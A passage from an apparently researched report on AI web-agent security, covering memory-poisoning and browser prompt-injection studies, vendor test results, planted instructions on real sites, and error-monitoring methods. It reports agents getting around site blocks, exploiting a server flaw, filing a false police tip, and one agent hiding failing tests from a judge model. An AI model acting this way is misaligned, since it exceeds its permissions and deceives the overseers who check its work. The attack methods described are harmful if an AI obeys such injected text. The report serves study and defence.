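Consolidation can make such text harder to catch because it may remove both the wording that gave an attack away and any sign that the text came from outside, according to *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026). With Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, attacks through consolidated memories succeeded in 93.3% of artificial cases. In another set, built from records of agent runs, they still succeeded in 51.8% of cases after a filter screened the content.

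Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, studied web agents that pick up hostile memories from pages they view. The agents ran on replica websites and kept raw records of earlier runs as their memory, according to Promptfoo's *Observation Poisons Agent Memory*. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that one altered product page could affect later tasks on other sites, and that agents were up to eight times as susceptible when clicks failed or text was garbled. This doesn't mean that most attacks succeeded, because the starting rate may have been low. AlgeriaTech also describes a demonstration by the security firm Palo Alto Networks, in which instructions from a web page entered an agent's long-term memory and made it leak later conversations. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

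*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage separately. The attacker controls only a document or page that the user gives to the assistant, and tries to make the assistant save a false claim about the user, such as that the user wants all exported files uploaded to a certain address. GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. The rates for the other four models were in between or slightly higher.

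Sonnet resisted mostly at the entry stage. To test the later stages, the researchers put false memories into the store themselves. When the user's next request was on a related subject, the memory system retrieved the false memory 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. Sonnet then acted on it in 60% of cases, and the other models in 79% to 89%. When the request was unrelated, retrieval fell to between 13% and 18%, and use fell to between 6% and 17%.

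End-to-end attacks on related requests succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. Multiplying GPT-5.4's success rates for the three stages gives 79%, which is higher than any model's end-to-end rate, so rates measured separately for each stage can overstate the total risk.

The high storage rates also required carefully tuned text. A program wrote, tested and revised versions of the hostile passage. With a simpler attack, a fake customer review, GPT-5.5 stored only 2.5% of the same false memories, though DeepSeek V4-Pro stored 59.5%. An attacker who controls a page could use tuned text, but the text on most hostile pages may be less carefully tuned.

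### One hostile passage in five memory systems

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared memory systems in *MemoryDojo* by following one hostile passage through a series of tasks. They added the passage to one tool result, such as the text of a message, during the first task and didn't interfere again. The later tasks were ordinary work in banking, travel, office software or the chat program Slack, each in a fresh context, so the passage could affect them only through memory. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna before any tuning of the hostile text. "Stored" includes reworded and partial copies.

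| Memory system | Runs that stored the passage | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which it took effect | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

The agent followed the hostile passage during the first task in 21% to 25% of runs, but four of the five systems stored it almost every time. The systems build their memories from the session record, which includes whatever the tools returned. An agent can therefore ignore an attack in one session and still have it in memory in later ones, and a single-session test would count that run as a successful defence.

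Whether a memory system stores hostile text is also a poor predictor of later harm. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the hostile passage word for word, but its search returned short facts about relationships, not the passage. Tuning the hostile text to each of the five memory systems raised the share of affected runs in every system, to between 30% (Graphiti) and 71% (A-MEM).

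The passage also spread within the memory. When an agent followed it in a later task, the system could save a record of that task as a new hostile entry. In A-MEM, about 40% of the tasks that retrieved hostile text retrieved at least one of these new entries. Xiong and colleagues found in their experiments that stored mistakes spread in the same way without an attacker.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. Yang and colleagues loaded each system with about 48 harmless conversations before a series of tasks from all four areas. The passage then took effect in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. But because each series had up to 60 tasks, 45% of Memora's runs still had at least one affected task.

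The attacker in this experiment has roughly the same access as someone who can post text where an agent might read it. However, the agent in the experiment always sees the attacker's text, whereas a real agent might never open the hostile page. The tuning process also used a description of the memory system, which a real attacker may not have.

### The chance of at least one effect

Suppose an agent reads a hostile page once and stores its text with probability s = 0.6. If it does, it has a probability r = 0.2 of retrieving and following the text in each later task. The chance of at least one effect over n tasks is

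s × [1 − (1 − r)^n]

For ten tasks, this gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 54%. The total can never exceed 60%, because the agent stores the text only once. Treating each task as a separate 12% risk (0.6 × 0.2) would wrongly give 72%.

The calculation assumes that nobody deletes the text, that r stays the same, and that the later tasks are independent once the text is in memory. Yang and colleagues' results for Letta do not fit the last assumption. The passage took effect in 15.3% of later tasks. Every run had at least two later tasks, so if the effects were independent, the passage would have taken effect in at least 28% of runs, but it did so in only 17%. If the affected runs were of average length, the passage took effect in about nine out of ten of their later tasks. Letta keeps some of its memory permanently in the context, which may explain why an attack keeps working once it gets in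 there.

As with repeated attacks within a session, this kind of dependence lowers the chance that at least one task is affected. If one stored passage in five works every time and the rest never work, that chance falls from 54% to 12%. The expected number of affected tasks remains 1.2 out of ten, because the attack harms fewer users but harms each of them repeatedly.

The value of r can also change over time. In four of the five memory systems, the passage took effect less often as more tasks went by. If r starts at 0.2 and shrinks by a fifth after each task, the ten-task risk drops to about 37%. New copies of the passage tend to raise r, since each one gives the search another chance to find it.

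## Deployed agents: product tests, planted instructions and unintended actions

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the model, the website and the attack. Deployed agents are finished products that include their makers' safeguards. They run in browsers that may already be signed in to the user's email, and they open pages that nobody prepared for a test. Evidence about these products comes from outside testers, the makers' own measurements, searches of the public web for planted instructions, and reports of agents that did something unwanted with no attacker involved.

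### How an agent can undo the same-origin policy

A browser often has pages from many sites open at once, and the user may be signed in to several. The same-origin policy, described earlier, stops code on a malicious page in one tab from reading a bank balance in another. The policy also applies when one page displays another in a frame called an iframe, as pages often do with adverts.

The policy restricts code, but a user can still read the balance in one tab and type it into the other, and an agent that acts for the user may be able to do the same. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a webmail page that carries an attacker's advert. The agent reads the advert along with the emails, and the advert contains an instruction to enter the summary into a form that automatically submits to the attacker. If the agent complies, it carries information from the emails across the boundary between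 the two sites without any code crossing it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

In the reverse attack, a malicious page displays a sensitive site in a frame. This is harder because many sensitive sites block other pages from framing them, and browsers may withhold the user's login in the frame. An attacker can also try to make the agent change something on another site, for example by filling in and submitting a form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call this action forgery.

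### Seven browsers compared

The products tested in early 2026 differed widely in what their agents could read and do. The table lists ChatGPT Atlas twice because Atlas had a separate Agent Mode for acting on pages.

| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Reads a masked password | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
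| Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | no | yes, if logged in | yes | yes |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | no | only through chat memory | no | with permission | with permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | no | yes | no |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes | yes | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | no | yes, except passwords | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no | no | no |
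| Brave Leo | no | with permission | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no | no |

Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet could all read frames from other sites and type into pages, so an attacker would need only a working prompt injection. Copilot could read other tabs freely but couldn't act on a page, so an attacker had no direct way to make it fill in a form. Microsoft has since added Copilot Cowork, an agent that can act, to Edge for Business, so that result may not hold for the newer product.

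For the last column, the user asked the agent to do whatever the page instructed. This tests whether an agent will take directions from a page at all, but unlike in a real injection, the user has authorized it to do so. Claude, Comet and Gemini still refused. Atlas complied, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner then used it to demonstrate data theft from a frame to the page around it and from the page to the frame. They found no injection that worked on the other three, but they did not try to develop a sophisticated one.

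Unlike the other agents, Claude's extension could run code inside any page or frame. The researchers first showed this by having it change a background colour. They then had it use this ability to forge an action on another site, by asking it directly rather than through an injection. An attacker who got an injection past Claude could therefore do more than one who got an injection past the other products.

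The tests show what each agent did, which may differ from what it can do. Firefox's restriction was clearly built in, because the browser sent the model only the text of the outer page. Atlas in its ordinary mode sometimes included text from frames in early trials but later stopped. Its limit may therefore have depended on the model's behaviour, which a cleverer request might change. The products also changed quickly, and Gemini gained the ability to type during the study.

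Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the makers more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, while Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the study appeared. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The report did lack one, but the injection is only part of the problem. An agent that can read a user's email and type into a stranger's form will leak the email as soon as anyone finds an injection that works. The researchers advised people to avoid such browsers for now.

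### LayerX's test of six products

In June 2026, LayerX published an attack that included a working injection. The company sells security software, so it benefits when customers worry about AI browsers. According to *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026), LayerX tested Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. A web page led each agent to treat its task as a game with its own rules, then presented copying private data as the next move.

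Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that all six agents copied the user's login credentials and sent them to the attacker, and that none flagged this as a breach of its rules. The credentials were a harmless text file that LayerX had prepared. In a real attack, the agent could have taken data from any site where the user was logged in.

OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. According to LayerX, the only source on this point, Anthropic tried to fix it but the patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller makers did not respond. OpenAI's fix is good evidence that the flaw was real, despite LayerX's commercial interest.

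Comet and Claude had refused to follow the page's instructions in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple test, but both failed here. This supports the researchers' warning that an agent's refusal of a crude attempt is weak evidence that it will refuse a more careful one.

The attack worked at least once on each of the six products, but this doesn't mean it works every time. Neither Mascellino nor Horne gives the number of attempts. If an attack works on an agent 5% of the time, a tester who tries it 60 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. LayerX had reported the attack to the makers between October 2025 and January 2026, so the original findings were at least five months old when the public read them.

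### What the makers measure

A developer can run far more test attacks than an outside tester and can switch its safeguards on and off. The most detailed figures for browser use come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the test report Anthropic published with the model. Attempts to inject instructions succeeded 31.5% of the time with safeguards off and 0.5% of the time with them on.

Professional red-teamers, who are paid to test systems by attacking them, wrote these attacks. They worked in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the models' training, with ten attempts against each model per environment. A program checked whether the attacker's goal had been reached. Anthropic counted only the injections that the model saw, so an agent that got lost before reaching the hostile text was not counted as having resisted it. The agent ran with thinking turned on.

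The card also includes tests in which Shade, an adaptive program made by the security firm Gray Swan, wrote and revised the attacks. The table shows these tests alongside the browser results and an earlier browser test from November 2025.

| Model and setting | Attacker | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Adaptive program, 100 attempts per environment | Attacks the model encountered | 8.0% | 1.4% |
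| Opus 4.8, browser | Professional red-teamers, 10 attempts in each of 129 environments | Attempts the model saw | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | The same | Environments with at least one success | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4.8, whole computer | Shade, 14 test cases | Success on a single attempt | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| Opus 4.8, whole computer | Shade, 14 test cases | At least one success in 200 attempts | 50.0% | 57.1% |
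| Opus 4.8, coding | Shade, 40 scenarios | Success on a single attempt | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Shade, 40 scenarios | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.5% | 37.5% |

The safeguards cut successful attempts about sixtyfold in the browser, but by less than a third when the agent operated a whole computer through its screen. When each whole-computer test case was attempted 200 times, the safeguards made no measurable difference. The share of test cases with at least one successful attempt rose from 50.0% to 57.1%, but that difference is a single test case out of 14, in which one attempt in 200 succeeded. The 0.5% figure therefore applies only to one kind of product facing one set of attacks, and does not represent Claude in general.

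In the browser tests, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, but ten attempts produced at least one success in 62.8% of environments. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that figure would have been 98%, so some environments were much easier to attack than others. With safeguards on, about six attempts succeeded across five of the 129 environments. Most of those five must have had only one successful attempt in ten, which a test with a single attempt per environment would usually have missed.

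The red-teamers developed their attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the other models. With safeguards on, 4.2% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7. The drop to 0.5% for Opus 4.8 may be partly because the attacks were designed for a different model, and Anthropic warns that they may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

Thinking raised the success rate of attacks on the unprotected Opus 4.8 in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%, but in coding it lowered the rate for a single attempt from 17.4% to 7.0%. Reasoning therefore doesn't generally protect a model against instructions planted by others, even if it helps against the model's own past mistakes.

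The table's rows for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 also cannot show a trend, because the two models faced different attacks. Anthropic replaces its browser attacks with stronger ones whenever its models start to resist nearly all of them, and Opus 4.8 had reached an attack success rate near zero on the previous set. Its higher rate without safeguards, 31.5% compared with 8.0% for Opus 4.5, therefore does not show that it is less resistant. The November 2025 results are more useful for comparing safeguards, because all of them faced the same attacker. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic's older safeguards lowered the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

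No prompt injection succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, a result that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats as a breakthrough. Opus 4.8 had already scored zero across 129 environments with safeguards on and thinking off. The Decoder doesn't mention whether the safeguards were on for Opus 5, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Resistance can also get worse from one version to the next. In tests on a whole computer without safeguards, a single attempt by Shade succeeded 0.46% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8, and Anthropic used the same attacker for both. The results for Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 therefore may not apply to the strongest models of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The system card for Fable 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz's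 (2026) review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's rates for its GPT-5.6 models, given earlier, cover emails and files as well as web pages, so they don't show which company's agents are safer.

Gray Swan ran a test that compares companies' models more fairly. For one week, expert red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking anonymised models in 12 scenarios, four of them in a browser. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did better than all comparable models from other companies, but worse than its own Opus 4.7. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's extra safeguards, while the other companies' models ran as sold. If those products include safeguards, the comparison favoured the other companies.

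All these rates measure how often attacks succeed once a model has read a hostile text. The exposure formula given earlier also requires the frequency with which a user's agent encounters such texts, which the rates leave out. Presumably, most people's agents will encounter few hostile texts, and those will be less skillfully written than the red-teamers' texts.

### Planted instructions on the public web

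Criminals have started to plant such texts. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns aimed at AI agents, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them. They hid the instructions from human visitors, either in text positioned off the screen or in structured data meant for machines.

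One site posed as the documentation for a Python software library. It told agents working on a coding task that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, then guided them through paying for the worthless key in cryptocurrency. The scam also targeted human programmers. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used a similar web address. Its hidden text told agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and to rank it first.

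Zscaler then built its own agent and tested it on the sites with 26 different language models. Four of the models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the false DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for comparison, but no model was fooled when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site. Contradictory evidence also protected some agents in the shopping experiments, though the attacker could often control that evidence, whereas a forger can't easily change the real DeBank site.

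The two campaigns show that planted instructions exist outside laboratories and that people are trying to make money from them, but not how common they are. Estimating that would require the number of pages searched as well as the number of campaigns found. It would also require a rule for which instructions count as planted, since many instructions on web pages are legitimate and some hidden ones may be jokes or researchers' tests.

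A simple count of hostile pages would also be misleading, because agents don't choose pages at random. One fake manual that appears first in the search results for a common error message could reach more agents than a thousand hostile comments on rarely opened pages. Users need to know what share of the pages an agent reads for their kind of work is hostile. That share may be much higher for an agent that looks up programming errors than for one that renews library books.

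Zscaler's result only partly shows how often the text works. Four of the 26 models (15%) paid, but that is not the chance that an agent will pay. The chance is lower if most people use models that refused. A model that pays on one visit in ten will probably look safe in a single test. And an agent can pay only if someone has given it access to money, as Zscaler evidently did in its test. Mascellino mentions no agent that paid outside Zscaler's own tests.

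If 1,000 agents with access to money opened the fake manual and 15% of them paid, the attacker would collect about $450. That is a poor return unless the site costs very little to build or attracts far more agents, so the price may be set low to stay below the amount at which an agent asks its user for approval. Because the return grows with the number of agents that can pay, the number of planted pages could rise quickly as more people let agents spend money, even if the agents' resistance stays the same.

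### A false tip to the police

At about 11:30 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about a real unsolved killing, although nobody had attacked the model. This is one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

Anthropic had asked a Claude model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described a homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. The page didn't describe a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

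The model's instructions barred it from signing in anywhere, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive. But according to Anthropic, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions," and the listed limits did not clearly cover this form. A person would probably still have understood that a false statement to a murder inquiry breaks the spirit of those limits.

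The episode looks much like the cases in which agents filled in a credit card field that their task didn't need. The page offered an action that resembled what the agent was supposed to do, and the agent took it. A filter for hostile text would have found nothing, because the police's request for information was honest. A monitor that compares each action with the user's request might also have missed the error, since the user had asked the agent to make up tasks and do them. Once the agent had sent the form, it couldn't take the statement back through the browser.

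The tip did little harm, mainly because the police system marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the submission. The police learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, and only then found the record in their own files. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

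The delay shows how an agent's error can stay hidden when neither side has a reason to look for it. The agent treated the submitted form as a completed task, and the police took it for more spam. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

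### How an obstacle becomes an unwanted action

Most of the other cases in Anthropic's October report began when Claude met an obstacle. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that a site offered only to people with a token or a paid account, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. In another case, it submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

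The agent loop helps explain this. When an action fails, the harness returns an error message, and the unmet goal remains in the context. The agent can then report that it is stuck or try something else. Trying something else is usually right, and it is how the agent in the Delta flight search got back to the airline's site and how agents recover from broken links.

A technical fault and a deliberate restriction can look the same to an agent. A message such as "access denied" may mean that the page has a temporary problem, that the user's login has expired, or that the site's owner doesn't want the agent there. If the agent treats all three as faults, it will work around deliberate restrictions in the same way it recovers from errors.

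Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 4.8 inside the company recorded the reasoning behind some of these decisions. In certain evaluations where a program blocked access to some websites, the model occasionally considered whether the block was deliberate and then tried to get around it. In one case it wrote that "this is getting into evasion territory", but decided that the block was probably a misconfiguration and that it was seeking only public data. In other cases, a server reported too many requests, and the model retried despite instructions not to, on the grounds that stopping would waste good work.

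In one case, a second language model checked the agent's work by reading the last 400 kilobytes of the run's record, and sent the agent back to work if it found failing tests. The agent decided that this judge was wrong. It then set out to hide the earlier failures by avoiding the word "failed" and producing enough clean output to push them out of the part the judge could read.

The risk of a forbidden action also grows with the number of retries. Suppose an agent chooses a forbidden workaround on 0.5% of its retries. The risk is 0.5% if it retries once, but 9.5% over 20 retries. The real risk probably grows faster, because each failure rules out another permitted route, so a larger share of the remaining routes are forbidden. A generous step limit for hard tasks therefore also gives the agent more time to find a way around a rule.

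Weak agents are less likely to do this, because an agent has to be inventive to think of using a link-shortening service. When buttons in the StressWeb tests needed a double click, many agents repeated the single click that had failed, which wasted steps but did no harm. Better models don't necessarily behave worse, however. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 got around restrictions less often than Opus 4.7 overall, but about as often when the restriction limited network requests. The company says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

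### Why incident reports can't give a rate

Calculating the rate of unwanted actions requires the number of those actions and the number of runs in which they could have happened. Incident reports usually cover only some of the actions and omit the number of runs.

The number of incidents found depends on how thorough the search is. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 run records and found three incidents (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these runs in August while gathering records for the evaluation group METR, and found that they contained a fourth incident, from January.

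Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Neither total is a useful denominator for an incident rate, because most of the 481 million runs showed no sign of reaching the internet, and a web address in one of the 9.2 million records doesn't mean that the agent had an opportunity to break into anything. The count is too low if Claude tends to overlook the same kinds of misbehaviour when it reviews a run as when it acts.

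The count also depends on what the search is for. Anthropic published the result of that search on September 9 and found the police tip on September 28. The later finding is consistent with the earlier result, because the company considers the October cases much less severe than the break-ins, but it shows that the September 9 result was not a count of everything that had gone wrong.

Published reports also leave out some incidents. Anthropic's October report covers its own tests and internal use, so it excludes what Claude did for customers. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, according to Fortune. Differences between the two companies' totals would mostly reflect how much each monitors and chooses to publish, so comparing them would make the company that monitors more closely look worse.

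Anthropic does give a rate for one of the behaviours in Opus 4.8. Attempts to get around the website block appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single replies from the model). A web task can take a hundred replies, so if the attempts were spread evenly, a rate just under 0.01% could mean that nearly 1% of such tasks included one. The rate also counts replies in which the model met no block, so it doesn't measure how often Claude respects a block when it meets one.

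The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. This rate applies to a model asked to break into a simulated network, and nobody has published an equivalent count for an agent asked to book a flight.

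## Trials of methods for catching and undoing errors

Methods for handling an agent's errors differ most in when they act. Timing matters because a check made after a purchase can reveal a mistake but is too late to prevent it. Most trials so far used coding, customer-service or desktop tasks, so the gains in those trials may not carry over to web pages.

### Checks before state-changing actions

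In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether all of an agent's actions matter equally to failure. They compared failed runs of a task with successful ones, and called the first action where a failed run departed from a successful one a decisive deviation. For example, if both runs look up a booking, but the successful run then asks the customer a question while the failed run cancels the booking, the cancellation is the decisive deviation. That action may not have caused the failure, because the run could have failed over something it did later.

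Their main evidence is a count of actions on τ-Bench, where agents use software tools to handle requests from airline and shop customers. For each run, they measured the difference between the number of state-changing actions and the number in the reference, and did the same for all other actions. For GPT-5 on airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing action multiplied the odds of success by 0.13, compared with 0.96 for other actions. An 80% chance of success would fall to 34% in the first case and 79% in the second. The other models and the shop tasks showed the same pattern.

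Part of this effect comes from the scoring, since τ-Bench largely grades the final state of a database and a run with one cancellation too many will almost always fail. The counts also miss some errors, such as cancelling the wrong booking, which leaves the number of cancellations unchanged. Still, state-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of steps, so it makes sense to concentrate checks on them.

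SABER adds a second model that checks each proposed action. If the action would change something, the second model describes it in plain language and asks the user to confirm. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and selects which earlier parts of the conversation the agent sees. The table shows success rates on a version of τ-Bench in which Cuadron and colleagues had corrected the faulty tasks.

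| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Shop, without SABER | Shop, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

Qwen gained the most. GPT-5's gain on the airline tasks was about one and a half tasks out of 50. In a separate test with Qwen on the airline tasks, reminders alone and confirmation alone each added about ten percentage points, and together they added about 21. On the shop tasks, each alone raised success to about 81%, but the combination reached only 77.7%. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, has no user to ask, so Qwen could use only the reminders there. Its success rate rose from 42.6% to 45.1%.

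Another language model played the customer in these tests and read every question. A person who has to answer seven to nine questions in a 50-step task may start approving without reading. SABER also carries out the agent's next action after the user's reply without another check, so if the user rejects a cancellation, the agent could immediately make a different unwanted change.

State-changing actions are also easier to recognize in customer service than on the web. A tool name like "cancel_reservation" describes the action, but an agent can't tell from the button label "Continue" alone whether a click will place an order.

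### Changing when the agent reads the page

A web agent usually reads the whole page before every action, even if nothing has changed. Gaur and Lane (2026), in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, argue that this fills the context with irrelevant text until the agent loses track of its task. In their design, a separate model call reads the page and returns only the elements that matter for the task. The main model plans several actions from this short list. After each action, ordinary code checks for four signals:

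- the browser has moved to a new address
- a new interactive element, such as a menu or dialog box, has appeared
- the action has failed
- the page has changed for a reason unrelated to the agent's action, such as a cookie banner loading

If the code finds none of these, the next planned action goes ahead. Otherwise, the separate call reads the page again and the main model makes a new plan.

Gaur and Lane illustrate their design with two imagined runs of an agent buying wireless headphones for under $200. In both, a cookie banner covers the "Add to Cart" button. A standard agent dismisses the banner, believes it has added the headphones, later finds an empty cart and starts to check out with a wired pair for $350. An agent using their design dismisses the banner, clicks the button and gets a new page reading that shows one item in the cart. It completes the purchase in 12 actions with six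 page readings. Gaur and Lane did no experiments, so they have not measured whether the design helps.

Some errors would produce no signal, such as when a price changes or the agent picks the wrong option from a menu and nothing else on the page changes. Re-grounding at regular intervals could catch some of these errors but would require more readings. The separate call can also misread the page or leave out something important, and the main model never sees the page itself. Harnesses that already discard old pages would also avoid much of the build-up in the example. Gaur and Lane cite evidence that weaker models do better with a compact page description, but stronger ones can do better with the full code.

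### Monitors that look for the first error

A monitor that could find the first error during a run could stop the agent before the damage spreads. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can find the first error in finished runs. People labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or wrong, and 20 models tried to reproduce the labels. The tasks included web research, customer service and calls to software tools.

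The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking turned on, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. The second figure is inflated because a run with no errors counts as correct when the model flags none, which raises the scores of models that rarely flag anything. On one set of questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B labelled only 34.6% of steps correctly but scored 53.6% on first errors. The runs were fairly short, averaging between 3 and 16 steps depending on the task and outcome.

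Mistakes are harder to locate in longer runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs in programming, command-line work and science for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The programming and command-line runs averaged about 30 steps, and some runs reached 200. The best of six models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, located the first mistake in 26.8% of the programming runs and 32.3% of the command-line runs. One likely reason for these low rates is that errors cluster. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong, so a monitor has to work out which of many wrong steps came first.

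Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small 4-billion-parameter model, on the human labels. Scout located first mistakes better than the six larger models. Using it to choose among several complete attempts at the same task raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench (75.6% to 78.0%) and a biology benchmark (50.1% to 53.2%).

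Scoring individual steps can also help with web research. Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking enabled, choose among eight attempts at each question in GAIA, a set of research questions. It chose a correct attempt for 56.6% of questions when it judged only the outcomes and 64.2% when it also scored the steps. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, which would make the gain about four questions.

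This method suits coding because the harness can run each attempt on a separate copy of the files and discard the rest. On the web, five attempts at booking a flight could buy five tickets, and the harness can't discard the extra four. Several attempts therefore make sense only for the part of a web task that comes before any state-changing action. The judges compared only finished runs, so the trials don't show whether interrupting a run at its first error would help.

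*PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. Its agent writes a plan, carries it out and then looks for the earliest step that the evidence contradicts. It keeps everything before that step and redoes the rest. On shopping-planning tasks, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 50.8% to 55.8% when the model itself judged which requirements it had missed. When the benchmark's checker listed the unmet requirements, without explaining how to meet them, the rate reached 98.3%. The model was far better at repairing its plans than at identifying what was wrong with them. Hints also helped, but much less, when Hu and colleagues restarted agents inside their own failed runs, perhaps because those agents had to undo changes they had already made.

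### Training agents to recover

Another approach is to train the agent to handle its own errors. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called GUI-RobustEval from failed runs of desktop agents and had experts mark where each run went wrong. The benchmark replays a run to a chosen point after the error, then hands control to the agent being tested. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of tasks when it took over one step after the error and 33.5% when it took over five steps after it.

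To recover from an error, an agent must be able to operate the screen as well as recognize what went wrong. GPT-5.1 recognized about 34% of errors, whether it worked alone or with a small model that located the right place to click. Five steps after the error, however, it completed 11.2% of tasks alone and 29.1% with the small model.

Bu and colleagues built RoTS, a system that produces training examples by running agents repeatedly on 20,000 desktop tasks. It restarts successful runs at steps where the agent seems likely to err, which exposes new kinds of mistakes. It restarts failed runs at the error, with advice drawn from other attempts, which produces examples of recovery. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-32B on 800,000 steps, a tenth of which show the agent reflecting on an error.

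The trained model succeeded on 47.4% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 34.1% for OpenCUA-32B, another open model of the same size. It succeeded in all four attempts on 33.8% of tasks, compared with 15.5% for OpenCUA-32B. The two models' training differed in many ways, so better recovery may explain only part of the gap. In a smaller experiment that better isolates the effect of recovery, Bu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 steps, including 10,000 examples of reflection. When they replaced reflections on human mistakes with reflections on agents' own mistakes, success on OSWorld rose from 16.1% to 18.8%.

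Too much reflection lowered performance. With RoTS data throughout, the small model scored 21.4% when 10% of the steps showed reflection and 14.8% when 30% did, which was lower than its score with no reflection. Even the fully trained models sometimes wasted steps on needless reflection.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

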